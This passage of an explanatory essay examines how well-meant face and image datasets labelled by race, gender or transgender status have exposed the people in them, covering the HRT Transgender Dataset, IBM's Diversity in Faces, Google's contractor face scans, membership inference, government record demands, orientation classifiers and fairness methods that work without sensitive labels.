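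Keyes and Austin respond by citing the university's own rules, which required an application if a researcher could identify any individual from the data, even if the data were originally public. They quote the 2021 version of the rules, and the university declined to speculate about what it would have done in 2012. They also had to find out whether identification was possible so that they could notify the people in the dataset. Starting from links nearly ten years old, they reconstructed 29 of the videos and the profiles of the people who had posted them. In 17 cases they found a name, an email address or another social media account. Linking a record back to a particular person is called re-identification, and the two academics did it with ordinary tools. They wrote to seven of the people, but none replied.

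Meanwhile, the data had spread widely. The emails contained 16 requests for it from 15 institutions in seven countries, and the team had approved them all. The requests came from computer vision, psychology, marketing and business studies, and some were for undergraduate projects. One project put the images on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where members of the public were paid to label them. Recipients also passed on copies. One received the data as a doctoral student, became a professor elsewhere and gave it to his own students. He later told the auditors he could not remember sharing it. A trans researcher who had obtained the data decided not to use it.

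Researchers also printed pictures from the dataset in their papers, often showing faces from before and after transition side by side. In 2017 one of the people pictured asked Ricanek to remove an image. He replied that he would ask, but that the article dated from 2013 and it might be impossible to remove the image from "bootlegged copies". Another person pictured told him that having images from before her transition made public was her biggest nightmare. Keyes and Austin therefore cite none of the papers that contain the pictures.

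The documented harm is this loss of control, but the larger fear is that someone will use the images, or a system tested on them, to pick out trans people at a border or in the street. None of these accounts describes such a case, but few of the researchers who received copies answered the auditors' questions, so nobody can rule it out. Ricanek apologised in 2017 and told VentureBeat in 2022 that he probably would not do the work again.

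### IBM measures a million faces

IBM had a much clearer claim to be helping people whom facial recognition served badly. In *Diversity in Faces*, Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) examined eight face datasets and found that in six of them, more than 80 percent of the faces had lighter skin. They argued that developers could not fix such imbalances by accounting only for age, gender and skin colour, because faces also differ in shape and proportion. IBM therefore offered researchers detailed measurements of about 970,000 faces to help them study what a diverse dataset needs to contain.

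The faces came from YFCC100M, a list of about 100 million items on the photo-sharing site Flickr. IBM's program first checked that each link still worked and that the photograph had a Creative Commons licence. The paper describes no other permission check. The program then found the faces and discarded those that were too small, blurred or turned away. It marked 68 points on each remaining face and used them to calculate, among other things, 28 measures of distance, area and proportion. Other programs guessed age and gender.

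For skin colour, IBM used a formula called the individual typology angle:

ITA = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180/π

L is the lightness of a pixel of skin and b is its yellowness. A pixel with L = 70 and b = 15 scores about 53 degrees, and one with L = 40 and the same yellowness scores about −34, so darker skin scores lower. A computer can calculate this angle directly from an image, so IBM could describe a million people without contacting any of them. Merler and colleagues preferred the angle to the Fitzpatrick scale because a dermatologist usually has to assign a Fitzpatrick type.

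These labels are all inferred, and Merler and colleagues acknowledged some of the labels' weaknesses. They wrote that their age program was unlikely to be fair and that sorting people into male and female was incomplete, but they still used both.

In March 2019, NBC News reported that the photographs in IBM's dataset had come from Flickr. IBM replied that it was committed to fairness and accuracy, had limited access to verified researchers, and would let people opt out. It also described the project as research, not a commercial use, according to Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019). Jessamyn West, one of the photographers, told Axios she worried less about her own pictures than about "mission creep", in which permission given for one purpose is taken to cover another.

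Opting out was difficult. Photographers had to email IBM links to the pictures they wanted removed, but IBM did not reveal whose accounts it had used, as Price (2019) pointed out in *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software*. People photographed by someone else had even less chance of finding themselves. Leaving out names made the people pictured harder to identify, but it also meant they could not search for themselves.

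### The Illinois lawsuits

Illinois law lets people sue companies that collect measurements of their faces without consent. In 2020, Illinois residents whose pictures were in Diversity in Faces sued IBM and four companies accused of obtaining the dataset: FaceFirst, Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The complaint sought $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional one, according to *IBM Diversity in Faces* (Harvey, 2021).

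IBM argued that the law excludes photographs. The judge rejected that argument and allowed most of the case to continue, as Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld* reported. The parties later agreed to end the cases against IBM and FaceFirst.

Microsoft and Amazon won in 2022 without a trial, because the Illinois law did not apply to what they had done outside the state. The courts also found that neither company had used the dataset to train or improve its own facial recognition, according to Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies*. A court dismissed the case against Google in March 2024, but the plaintiffs amended their complaint, and Google's second attempt to have it dismissed succeeded only in part. Google then settled on undisclosed terms, according to Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric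 data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias*.

The litigation ended without a ruling on whether posting a photograph amounts to agreeing that a company may measure the faces in it. Evidence from the case showed that Microsoft and Amazon did not benefit from the dataset. In June 2020, IBM's chief executive told members of the US Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition.

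The documented harm is that IBM measured people's faces without their knowledge, often in pictures taken at family occasions. "Party", "family", "wedding" and "friends" were among the ten most common tags in the sample Harvey analysed. Critics feared that better facial recognition would be used to profile minorities, but none of the reports on the dataset links it to a case of such profiling.

### Face scans for a gift card

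Google's contractors did ask people, but former workers say they lied about what they were asking for. In 2019 Google was preparing Face Unlock, a feature that lets the Pixel 4 phone recognise its owner. Google wanted it to work on a diverse range of faces, which The Verge (2019) called a legitimate concern given facial recognition's poor record with people of colour. People who agreed to a scan received a $5 gift card.

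In October 2019, several people who had worked on Google's facial recognition project for Randstad, a staffing company, told the New York Daily News that their managers had instructed them to look for people with darker skin, including homeless people in Atlanta and students. A former contractor said homeless people were chosen because they were the least likely to talk to the media. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Randstad allegedly instructs workers to target people of color* (2019), workers described the scan as a "selfie game" or a survey and pressed people to sign the consent form without reading it. Vice's *Google is investigating why it trained facial recognition on dark-skinned homeless people* reports that teams also approached people attending the BET Awards in Los Angeles, which honour Black entertainers.

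These sources were anonymous, and Google would not confirm individual allegations. It confirmed that it had hired Randstad, and it suspended the programme and opened an investigation. Google executives wrote in an email, quoted in The New York Times' *Atlanta Asks Google Whether It Targeted Black Homeless People*, that their goal was a fair and secure feature that worked across skin tones and face shapes.

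Who gave the instruction is disputed. The Daily News reported that Google managers directed the contractors, but its source on Atlanta said that no Google manager was present when Randstad told workers to focus on Black homeless people. A later Daily News article, *City worker saw homeless people lined up to get $5 gift card*, included a photograph of homeless people queuing in an Atlanta park that May, which is some evidence that they were involved.

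Dark-skinned phone owners were most likely to benefit from the scans. Someone sleeping in an Atlanta park was unlikely to own a new Pixel 4, so the scans mostly helped people other than those who supplied them, even though they shared a skin tone. The reported harms are the deception and the pressure on people for whom five dollars was hard to refuse. Later misuse of the scans is a separate worry, and the reports give no evidence of it.

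### CloudWalk and Zimbabwe

In March 2018 Zimbabwe's government signed a partnership with CloudWalk Technology, a company from Guangzhou, China, for a national facial recognition programme. In July, Foreign Policy reported that the system would serve mainly security and law enforcement, and that access to Zimbabwean faces would help CloudWalk reduce its software's racial errors. CloudWalk's chief executive, Yao Zhiqiang, had told the Chinese press that software for Asian faces differs considerably from software for Black faces, because bone structure and features vary as well as colour.

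CloudWalk stood to gain a product it could sell across Africa, and the government stood to gain a surveillance system. Ordinary Zimbabweans might have gained fewer false matches. The reports mention no plan to ask them, and Zimbabwe had no comprehensive data protection law until 2021.

Zimbabwe's agreement with CloudWalk is well documented, but it remains unclear whether the country ever sent the company a large collection of faces. People who cite the deal as a completed transfer are going beyond the evidence. The fear is that a government with a long record of persecuting its opponents would use the system to find them. Better accuracy could add to this danger, because a system that recognises Black faces reliably is also better at finding a particular Black dissident.

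The worry became more reasonable in 2020, when the US Commerce Department restricted exports to CloudWalk, which it accused of enabling surveillance in Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghurs.

### Why public pictures seemed free to use

People posed for the first face datasets, signed consent forms and sometimes received a fee. Harvey (2022), in *Creative Commons Biometrics*, traces the move away from consent to Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs that researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst published in 2007. Its success made scraping normal. Keyes told the organisation AlgorithmWatch that many computer scientists still regard anything public as fair game (Kayser-Bril, *Face recognition data set of trans people still available online*).

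Open licences made the practice look lawful as well as normal. YFCC100M's creators called their list "free and legal to use", and other researchers repeated the idea. But a Creative Commons licence comes from the copyright holder, usually the photographer, and gives others permission to copy the picture. It does not mean that the people in the picture, such as a wedding guest in the background, agreed to anything. After the IBM story broke, Creative Commons wrote in *Use and Fair Use* that copyright is not a good tool for protecting privacy or dealing with research ethics.

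The licences also have conditions that dataset makers often ignored. Harvey found that 97 percent of the Creative Commons images on Flickr had at least one restriction, such as a ban on commercial use or a requirement to credit the photographer. IBM did not publicly credit any of the photographers. But crediting them can make the privacy problem worse, because if the picture is a self-portrait, the credit puts a real name beside the measurements of that person's face. Harvey argues that such a dataset must break either the licence or the laws that protect biometric data.

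Wilmington's review board decided that it had nothing to review because the images came from a public website. Companies face even less scrutiny, because the US rules on human subjects mainly cover federally funded research. In Atlanta, workers met people face to face and gave them a form to sign before scanning them, but by the workers' accounts people still had little idea what they were agreeing to.

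Once a dataset is released, its makers rarely try to recall it. Researchers who had received the HRT dataset told Keyes and Austin that Ricanek had never asked them to destroy their copies, or even told them about the controversy. Harvey found that several face datasets reappeared online soon after their makers withdrew them. Other researchers build new datasets from old ones. The faces in MegaFace, another large collection, came from YFCC100M, and those in DiveFace came from MegaFace. DiveFace's makers sorted about 24,000 people by gender and into three broad ethnic groups.

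An organisation that controls a copy of a dataset can remove it quickly. Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and AI models, took down its copy of FairFace within hours of a complaint. Relying on individuals to object achieves much less. The chip maker NVIDIA gave people a way to opt out of its collection of 70,000 Flickr faces, but by 2022 Harvey could find no photograph that the company had removed.

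## How can a dataset made with good intentions be turned against the people in it?

Organisations often record people's race, gender or sexuality to check whether their systems treat some groups worse than others. *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (Andrus and Villeneuve, 2022) describes six risks of doing so, three of which concern individuals. The data can expose someone's identity to people who will discriminate against or attack them. It can put someone in the wrong category, or in a scheme with no category that fits. The organisation holding the data can also use it for a purpose other than the one people gave it for, which is known as secondary use.

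The other three harms concern whole communities. Collecting the data can extend surveillance of a group, impose a definition that its members reject, and leave the company holding the data to decide what counts as unfair. These harms can reach people who never gave any data. For example, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement bought mobile phone location data and used it to model how undocumented immigrants move. Andrus and Villeneuve point out that knowing the status of some people can make it possible to watch many others like them.

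A well-meant image dataset could cause harm if it is stolen, the people in it are re-identified, a government demands it, its owner or policy changes, or a developer uses its labels to build a program that guesses the labelled trait in strangers. Uncontrolled copying, re-identification and trait-guessing have happened with pictures of faces. The known cases of government demands and hostile new owners involve population registers, refugee files and medical records, so applying them to AI image datasets is an inference.

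### Leaks and loose copies

Most public image datasets can be misused without being stolen. Anyone can download CommonPool, and the folder that held the HRT Transgender Dataset stayed reachable for years after its makers said they had stopped sharing it. Theft matters more for careful collections, such as a company's private test set of disabled volunteers who supplied their own labels, because those labels are more reliable than any a thief could scrape.

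Images collected to protect people can be turned against them, as happened at Tea, a US app on which women warn one another about men they have dated. The app asked new users for a selfie to prove that they were women. In July 2025, users of the message board 4chan found and spread images from the app's storage, the news site 404 Media reported. Tea put the number at about 72,000, including some 13,000 selfies and identity documents. Although Tea wasn't using the images to train AI, a company that photographs trans or disabled volunteers for an AI dataset would hold much the same kind of file, with an identity label added.

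### Finding one person in a small group

Curators usually remove names before they share a dataset, but this protects people in a small group less than it seems to. Suppose a dataset describes 10,000 people, 50 of them trans, and gives everyone's age band and region so that developers can check how well a system works for each. Five age bands and ten regions make 50 combinations, with an average of 199 people who are not trans and one trans person in each. If the trans people are scattered at random, about 19 of them will be the only trans person in their age band and region.

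A colleague who knows that a particular trans woman took part, roughly how old she is and where she lives may find only one matching record, and can then read whatever else it contains, perhaps a former name or a medical history. Merging the age and location categories into two age bands and two regions would put 12 or 13 trans people in each combination, but developers could then no longer see whether the system fails older trans people in one part of the country.

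Photographs make much of this arithmetic irrelevant, because anyone who knows the woman can recognise her face. Merging categories also doesn't protect people when everyone in a dataset shares the trait. In the HRT Transgender Dataset, for example, being included was enough to reveal it. The dataset's auditors re-identified some of the people in it so that they could warn them.

### What a trained model gives away

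Deleting the dataset after training doesn't remove every trace of it. Models often respond differently to examples they were trained on, typically with more confidence. In a membership inference attack, someone submits a person's record to a model and uses the response to guess whether that record was in the training data.

Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks*, measured the danger as

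V = 2 × P(correct guess) − 1

for an attacker who faces members and non-members equally often. V is 0 for an attacker who does no better than tossing a coin and 1 for one who is always right. Small groups are at a disadvantage because the model has too few examples to learn what their members have in common, and its behaviour on the ones it has seen differs more from its behaviour on new ones.

The researchers tested this on artificial data. They kept one group at 2,500 people, varied the other from 100 to 2,500, and drew 200 pairs of datasets for each size. The smaller the second group was, the more exposed it was compared with the first, but the differences were only around a percentage point. Results on real records were similar. In US census data, V averaged 1.1 percent for the larger of two small neural networks, which means the attacker guessed correctly about 50.6 percent of the time.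 In Texas hospital records, V reached 6.6 percent, or 53.3 percent correct guesses. Exposure differed between racial groups for that network in both datasets, but not for an ordinary logistic regression, a much simpler model.

Low averages like these can hide serious exposure for a few people. If V averages 1 percent over 10,000 people, everyone might be very slightly exposed, or the attacker might be certain about 100 people and know nothing about the rest. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) found something closer to the second pattern in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*. They attacked models trained on seven kinds of medical data, which included 21,799 heart recordings and 377,110 chest X-rays, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*. For some patients the attack succeeded almost every time, even where its overall success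 was close to chance. Patients from under-represented groups were more likely to be exposed in this way, whether the researchers grouped people by disease, self-reported race, insurance, sex or type of scan.

*Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) tested, on chest X-rays, whether this happens because the model has learned to recognise race or sex. Askari and Golnari trained 200 small classifiers on top of each of several existing image models, using a random half of the patients each time, so that they could compare the classifiers' behaviour with and without any given person. How clearly a model's internal representation revealed a patient's sex, race or age barely predicted how exposed that patient was. Patients were more exposed if they were unusual, or if the classifier was larger or trained for longer.

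The size of the classifier greatly affected how many patients were highly exposed. With one image model, the share was 1.4 percent for a simple classifier and 59.6 percent for a more complex one, though the two diagnosed disease about equally well. The image model had earlier been trained on some of the same X-rays, which probably inflated these figures. On a second collection, the shares were 1.5 and 16.8 percent. A developer can apparently spare many people this exposure, with little loss of accuracy, by choosing the simpler classifier.

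Methods that make a model fairer can change whose privacy is at risk. Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, tested five of these methods on six widely used datasets and found no uniform rise in risk. The effect depended on the model, the method and the size of the subgroup. Kulynych and colleagues found that one fairness method created a difference in risk between racial groups in the hospital data, where the ordinary model had none.

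There is much less evidence from faces. *Effects of Differential Privacy and Data Skewness on Membership Inference Vulnerability* (2019) includes a close comparison of four images of minority faces with three of white men, and concludes that the majority had the advantage. Seven images are too few to show how common a mechanism is, though they can illustrate it.

In membership inference, the attacker must already have a person's record and learns only that it was in the training data. That is dangerous if the data come from an HIV clinic or consist entirely of trans people, though harmless if they show a cross-section of the public. *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz) studies a more direct threat called attribute inference, in which an attacker who knows some facts about a person in the training data queries the model to infer a sensitive one. Some groups are more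 at risk from it than others. Both attacks matter mainly for private datasets, since an attacker can open a public one directly.

### When a government demands the records

Governments used ordinary administrative records to find people long before AI. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) collects cases. Before the Second World War, Dutch officials built an unusually thorough population register, which included religion, to run a welfare state and a civil service. The German occupiers didn't have to redesign it. They used it, along with a registration of Jews that they ordered in 1941, to find people for deportation. About 73 percent of the Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with about 40 percent in Belgium and 25 percent in France. Registration can't explain the whole difference, because the countries also differed in how the Germans governed them and how far the local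 police cooperated.

The Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority from Myanmar, faced the same problem through an aid programme. After hundreds of thousands of them fled Myanmar's army to Bangladesh in 2017, the UN refugee agency and the Bangladeshi government registered them and issued cards they needed to receive aid. Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) reports that Bangladesh then submitted at least 830,000 names to Myanmar, with biometric and other data, so that Myanmar could decide who might return. The UN agency replied that it had explained this purpose and asked for permission, but most of the refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed said nobody had told them.

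The US government has been seeking medical records of transgender minors. In July 2025 the Justice Department announced it had sent more than 20 subpoenas to doctors and clinics that provide gender-affirming care, which includes puberty blockers and hormones. In 2026 it also began seeking records through criminal investigations. Associated Press' *Judge temporarily blocks subpoenas in criminal probe of transgender care* (2026) reports that on June 24 a federal judge temporarily blocked subpoenas for the records of patients at New York hospitals. The Advocate's *Federal judge blocks DOJ from getting its hands on trans children's private* (2026) reports that a week later another order protected patients of Stanford's children's hospital in California, whose records prosecutors had sought through a grand jury.

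Appeals courts have since ruled both for and against the Justice Department. On August 14 one revived a subpoena to a provider of gender-affirming care (Scarcella, 2026, *US appeals court revives Justice Department subpoena to gender-affirming care provider*). The judges held that President Trump's goal of ending such care was not improper and was no reason to quash the subpoena (ABC News, 2026, *Appeals court sides with Trump in fight over subpoena of gender-affirming care*). On August 26 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit refused to let prosecutors have the New York records while the case continues. Geidner (2026), a legal journalist, noted that two of the three judges were Trump appointees and that none recorded a dissent. The New York records remained private at the end of August, but only under an injunction that the Justice Department was appealing.

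State officials have made similar demands. In 2023 Vanderbilt University Medical Center told patients of its transgender clinic that it had given their records to Tennessee's attorney general, who was investigating the clinic's billing. No court order protected the records.

A university laboratory holding a few thousand labelled photographs might be less able to resist a subpoena than these hospitals. Hospitals have lawyers, confidentiality laws and patients who can sue, while the laboratory may have no one whose job is to handle such demands. However, medical records include names, addresses and diagnoses, so a government with access to them has less reason to seek out a research dataset.

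### A new owner or a new rule

Data can outlast the government, company or law under which people agreed to its collection. Foreign donors helped Afghanistan's former government build databases of fingerprints, iris scans and photographs, partly to stop fraud in the army's payroll. When the Taliban took over in August 2021, they gained control of these systems. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* (2022) includes a former military commander's account of the Taliban scanning his fingerprints and irises while they held him. The organisation warned that the Taliban could use the databases to find people who had worked for the former government, though it is unclear how often they have done so.

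Even a stable democracy can lift the protections on data it has collected. In 1942 the US Congress loosened the confidentiality rule for the census. Seltzer and Anderson describe how the Census Bureau gave the army counts of Japanese Americans in small areas, which helped it remove them from the West Coast. The two researchers later found that in 1943 the bureau had also released the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area.

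A dataset can also be sold if the company that holds it fails. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025, its customers' genetic data was put up for sale. A non-profit led by one of the company's founders bought the data and promised to honour the existing privacy terms, but the customers had no vote on the buyer. The same could happen to labelled photographs that a start-up had paid disabled people for.

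In documented cases, other people have used face images for their own purposes while the original owner did nothing or didn't notice. Clearview AI claimed to have collected over three billion images from social media, along with personal information from the profiles, and it sells face searches to the police. Andrus and Villeneuve use it as an example of data misuse. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that users of MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's research collection of about 10 million face images, included SenseTime and Megvii, two Chinese companies that supplied equipment to officials in Xinjiang. Microsoft had taken the collection down by then, but copies still circulated.

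Secondary use also makes people less willing to reveal personal information. After users of the gay dating app Grindr learned that it had shared their HIV status with analytics firms, far fewer disclosed it on the app, according to Andrus and Villeneuve. If trans and disabled people react the same way, misuse of one dataset could make later ones less representative.

### Guessing the trait in strangers

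A developer can also use the labels to train a model that detects a trait, then run it on faces for which that trait was never recorded. Most of the people this puts at risk were never in the dataset.

The New York Times reported in April 2019 that Chinese police were using facial recognition to pick out Uyghurs by their appearance, and that in the city of Sanmenxia the system had checked whether people were Uyghurs 500,000 times in one month. A program can learn to do this only from examples that somebody has sorted by ethnicity. The newspaper named CloudWalk, the company that signed the agreement with Zimbabwe, as one of the suppliers.

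Programs can detect some traits that people can't see in an image. Doctors can't read a patient's race from a chest X-ray, but *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) showed that models trained with race labels easily learn to recognise patients' self-reported race. The study covered Asian, Black and white patients but left out Native Americans because there were too few to analyse.

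The best-known attempt to guess a hidden trait is a 2018 study of sexual orientation by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, then both at Stanford University. They took more than 35,000 pictures from a dating site, where people had stated whether they were looking for men or women. They used an existing face recognition program to turn each face into a list of numbers, and trained a simple classifier on those numbers. Given one gay and one straight man, the classifier picked the gay man 81 percent of the time from one photograph of each, and 91 percent from five. For women the figures were 74 and 83 percent. Human judges did little better than chance.

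The study caused an uproar, and two American LGBTQ organisations, GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, called it "junk science". In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell argued that the classifier might be relying on grooming, glasses and camera angle, not the shape of the face. In their survey of 8,000 Americans, straight women were more likely than lesbians to wear eyeshadow. Given a pair of one lesbian and one straight woman, guessing that the one wearing eyeshadow is straight, and tossing a coin if both or neither wear it, is right 63 percent of the time.

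Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, repeated the work at the University of Pretoria with 20,910 new dating-site photographs. Accuracy was 68 percent for men, well below the original study's, and 77 percent for women, about the same as the original's single-photograph figure. Both were well above chance. Leuner then blurred the faces until little more than brightness and colour remained, and a classifier still reached 63 percent for men and 72 percent for women. Much of the signal therefore can't come from fine details of the face. But changes to make-up, glasses and head angle didn't mislead the original kind of model, so eyeshadow can't fully explain the results either.

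In *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang replied to their critics that the classifier had done about as well on Facebook photographs as on dating-site photographs. They conceded that everyone in the study was white, that they had left out bisexual people, and that their subjects were open enough about their orientation to state it on a dating site.

Who is in danger depends on which side of this dispute is right. If the program responds to bone structure, a gay man in hiding can do little to avoid being identified. If it responds to grooming, it will mostly find people who already present themselves in a way that others read as gay, including straight people. Grooming habits from American dating sites probably wouldn't carry over to Kampala or Cairo, so anyone wanting a working detector there would need labelled pictures of local people. A dataset built to represent queer people worldwide would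 include such pictures.

### How often the guess is wrong

A detector that sounds accurate makes mostly false accusations when the trait is rare. Suppose that 1 percent of people have a trait and that a program is right about 90 percent of the people who have it and 90 percent of those who don't. Among 10,000 people, 100 have the trait, and the program flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 who don't. Of the 1,080 people flagged, 90 have the trait, or 1 in 12. In general,

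share of flags that are correct = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of people who have the trait, s is the share of them that the program flags, and f is the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake. With p at 7 percent and the other numbers unchanged, the share of correct flags rises from 8 to 40 percent.

This arithmetic, which critics often cite as proof that such detectors don't work, is only partly reassuring, because the operator can choose how many people to flag. Kosinski and Wang imagine 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, and a classifier like theirs that ranks them all by how likely they are to be gay. Of the 100 men ranked highest, 47 would be gay. Of the top 30, 23 would be, and of the top ten, nine. Most of the men arrested by a police force that wanted only a few arrests would be gay, if the classifier worked as well on its population as on white Americans from a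 dating site, which is doubtful.

Even a detector that is right about only one in 12 of the people it flags is useful to someone with other ways of checking. It reduces 10,000 people to 1,080 while missing only ten of the 100 being sought. Officers could then search those people's phones or question their neighbours. OpenGlobalRights, a site for human rights commentary, explains why this fear is realistic in parts of Africa. Egyptian police already use dating apps to entrap gay men, and Uganda's 2023 law includes the death penalty for what it calls "aggravated homosexuality". Burundi's president has said that gay people should be stoned in a stadium.

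The 990 people flagged by mistake are in danger too. A straight man whom the police suspect of being gay has no document that proves otherwise, and his family or employer may act against him without proof. A persecuting government may welcome the program's result as a pretext, whether or not it is accurate.

Kosinski and Wang defend publication by arguing that companies and governments already had these tools, that they themselves used only standard software and public data, and that gay people deserved a warning. They also argue that privacy can't be guaranteed in the long run and that safety depends on tolerant societies. The first argument has some force where dating profiles are public and plentiful, since a hostile government could collect its own examples. It is weaker where few trans or gay people dare to post pictures of themselves, because a carefully labelled research collection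 might be the only good training set.

A volunteer who gives a labelled photograph to such a collection can accept the risk of being recognised, but not on behalf of the strangers whom a program may later flag. Andrus and Villeneuve borrow the term "privacy dependencies" for cases like this, where one person's privacy depends on what similar people disclose. OpenGlobalRights concludes that the law should protect the privacy of groups as well as individuals.

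## Can developers find and reduce bias without holding sensitive labels?

A company that never records who is trans or disabled can't leak that information, hand it to the police or train a detector with it, but it also can't calculate whether its system performs worse for those people. Many companies already don't record this information, and concern for the people they might label is only one of the reasons.

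### Why developers don't have the labels

For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people who worked on algorithmic fairness or on rules for using personal data at 26 organisations, mostly technology companies. Almost all said the lack of demographic data was a significant barrier. Nearly every company that collected its own data knew its users' age and gender, and often used them to look for bias. Outside employment, health care and parts of finance, few companies knew users' race, so most didn't test for racial bias. "Every time we do one of these assessments, people ask, 'Where's race?'" said a product manager in social media.

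Privacy law was part of the reason. EU law gives extra protection to data on ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation, and company lawyers tended to avoid collecting such data on a large scale even where the law might have allowed it. They also feared that measuring discrimination without a plan to fix it would create evidence against the company. Other companies worried about bad publicity. Users often refused to provide the data, and a few of the practitioners weren't confident that their employer would keep it from being used for other purposes.

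Teams then test for bias on whatever attributes they have data for. One manager said the team put gender first because they could do something about it. A participant explained that US lending regulators don't enforce the ban on discriminating by sexuality because they know the data are hard to get.

Labels can also reveal problems outside the algorithm. At one health care organisation, a model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis for people who spoke English as a second language. Staff investigated and found that a lack of Spanish-language material about the infection was part of the problem. If the developers had deleted the language field to avoid discriminating, staff would not have known to investigate.

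Image datasets are particularly short of sensitive labels. *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (Andrews, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of 28 computer vision datasets used to study fairness. Only eight were built for that purpose, and most of those were for analysing faces. For the rest, researchers often ask annotators to guess the labels by eye.

Under EU law, developers are expected to try other methods before they collect sensitive labels to correct bias. Researchers have proposed training models without the labels, having a third party hold them, adding random noise to protect individuals' privacy, inferring the labels, and generating synthetic people.

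### Helping whoever the model serves worst

Ordinary training minimises a model's average loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on each example. A small group contributes little to the average, so the model can fail it and still score well. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use a technique called distributionally robust optimisation to change what the model is trained to minimise. In practice, the developer chooses a threshold η and minimises the average of

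max(loss − η, 0)²

Examples with a loss below η then count for nothing, and large losses count heavily.

Suppose model A has a loss of 0.2 on 90 percent of people and 1.0 on the other 10 percent, while model B has losses of 0.3 and 0.5 on the same two groups. Ordinary training selects A because its average loss is lower, at 0.28 against 0.32. With η at 0.3, A scores 0.1 × 0.7² = 0.049 and B scores 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004, so the new rule selects B without the developer needing to know who is in the 10 percent.

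Hashimoto and colleagues tried this on a program that suggests the next word as someone types, trained on tweets in African-American English and standard American English. They used feedback from 1,000 paid testers to simulate what would happen over time. Median satisfaction with tweets in African-American English, the minority dialect, rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users willing to keep the program rose from 70 to 85 percent. Satisfaction and retention fell slightly for standard American English. Retention matters because people who give up on a product stop supplying data, which makes the next version worse for people like them. But the researchers assigned each tester a dialect to type in, so the result is weak evidence of what actual speakers of African-American English would think.

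A high loss doesn't always mean that a group is badly served, because blurred and wrongly labelled photographs have high losses too. Hashimoto and colleagues call their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or university admissions, because the people it singles out may not be those who face discrimination. Small groups are also the hardest to protect this way. To guarantee a limit on the loss of a group with share α, the method has to guard against every reweighting of the data within a distance of (1/α − 1)². That distance is 81 for a group that makes up 10 percent of the data and 9,801 for one that makes up 1 percent. At such a large distance, the method could mainly reduce the loss on a few hundred spoiled photographs and do little for the trans people a developer wanted to protect.

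Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, train a second model, the adversary, alongside the main one. The adversary learns to predict where the main model goes wrong, using each person's recorded details and the correct answer. Those examples get more weight when the main model trains again, and the two models continue training in turns. The adversary is deliberately simple, so it can pick out errors that share some feature but not mistakes scattered at random.

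The researchers measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On US census records, AUC rose from 0.875 to 0.942 for the smallest group and from 0.867 to 0.881 for the worst-served group. On COMPAS, a set of records used to predict whether defendants will be arrested again, AUC for the worst-served group fell from 0.674 to 0.658.

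Lahoti and colleagues traced the difference to how well a simple model could predict people's race from the rest of the data. It was correct for 90 percent of people in the census records and 61 percent in COMPAS. The first figure makes the model look better than it is, because most people in those records are white. The method therefore helps a group only to the extent that membership can be predicted from the data. If a photograph contains no trace of a trait, the adversary cannot identify the people who have it.

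The method also suffers when the training labels are wrong, because it pushes the model back towards mistakes such as doctors' missed diagnoses.

Lahoti and colleagues measured their gains using race and sex labels that they had kept out of training. They concede that a developer without such labels would struggle to tell whether the method had worked. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of methods for partial or missing demographic data, still describes the field as emerging.

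### Letting someone else hold the labels

*Fairer machine learning in the real world* (Veale and Binns, 2017) proposed that a trusted third party could store the sensitive data, check a company's models for discrimination and help to correct them. At some American lenders, an internal compliance team with special access already does something similar, testing each finished model and sending it back if it discriminates. According to Andrus and colleagues, this can leave the engineers unaware of the effects of their own models.

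Auditors can sometimes check for bias using figures for whole groups instead of sensitive labels for individuals. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examines a program that profiled students in the Dutch student finance system. The auditors had no data on students' ethnic origin, so they used a tool that sorts students into clusters and looks for those the program treated differently. Attending vocational education and living close to one's parents stood out. Aggregate figures from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, showed that both were associated with a non-European migration background. This method depended on a state body that already held information on origin, and few trans people would want a government to hold an equivalent list of them.

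*Blind Justice* (Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues, 2018) raises two objections to trusted third parties. People must disclose their sensitive traits to an organisation that could be hacked, and the developer must show it a model that may be a trade secret. The organisation would also be an obvious target for a subpoena. Andrus and colleagues add that it would take over the awkward decisions about which groups matter and what to do about unfairness, and might never make them.

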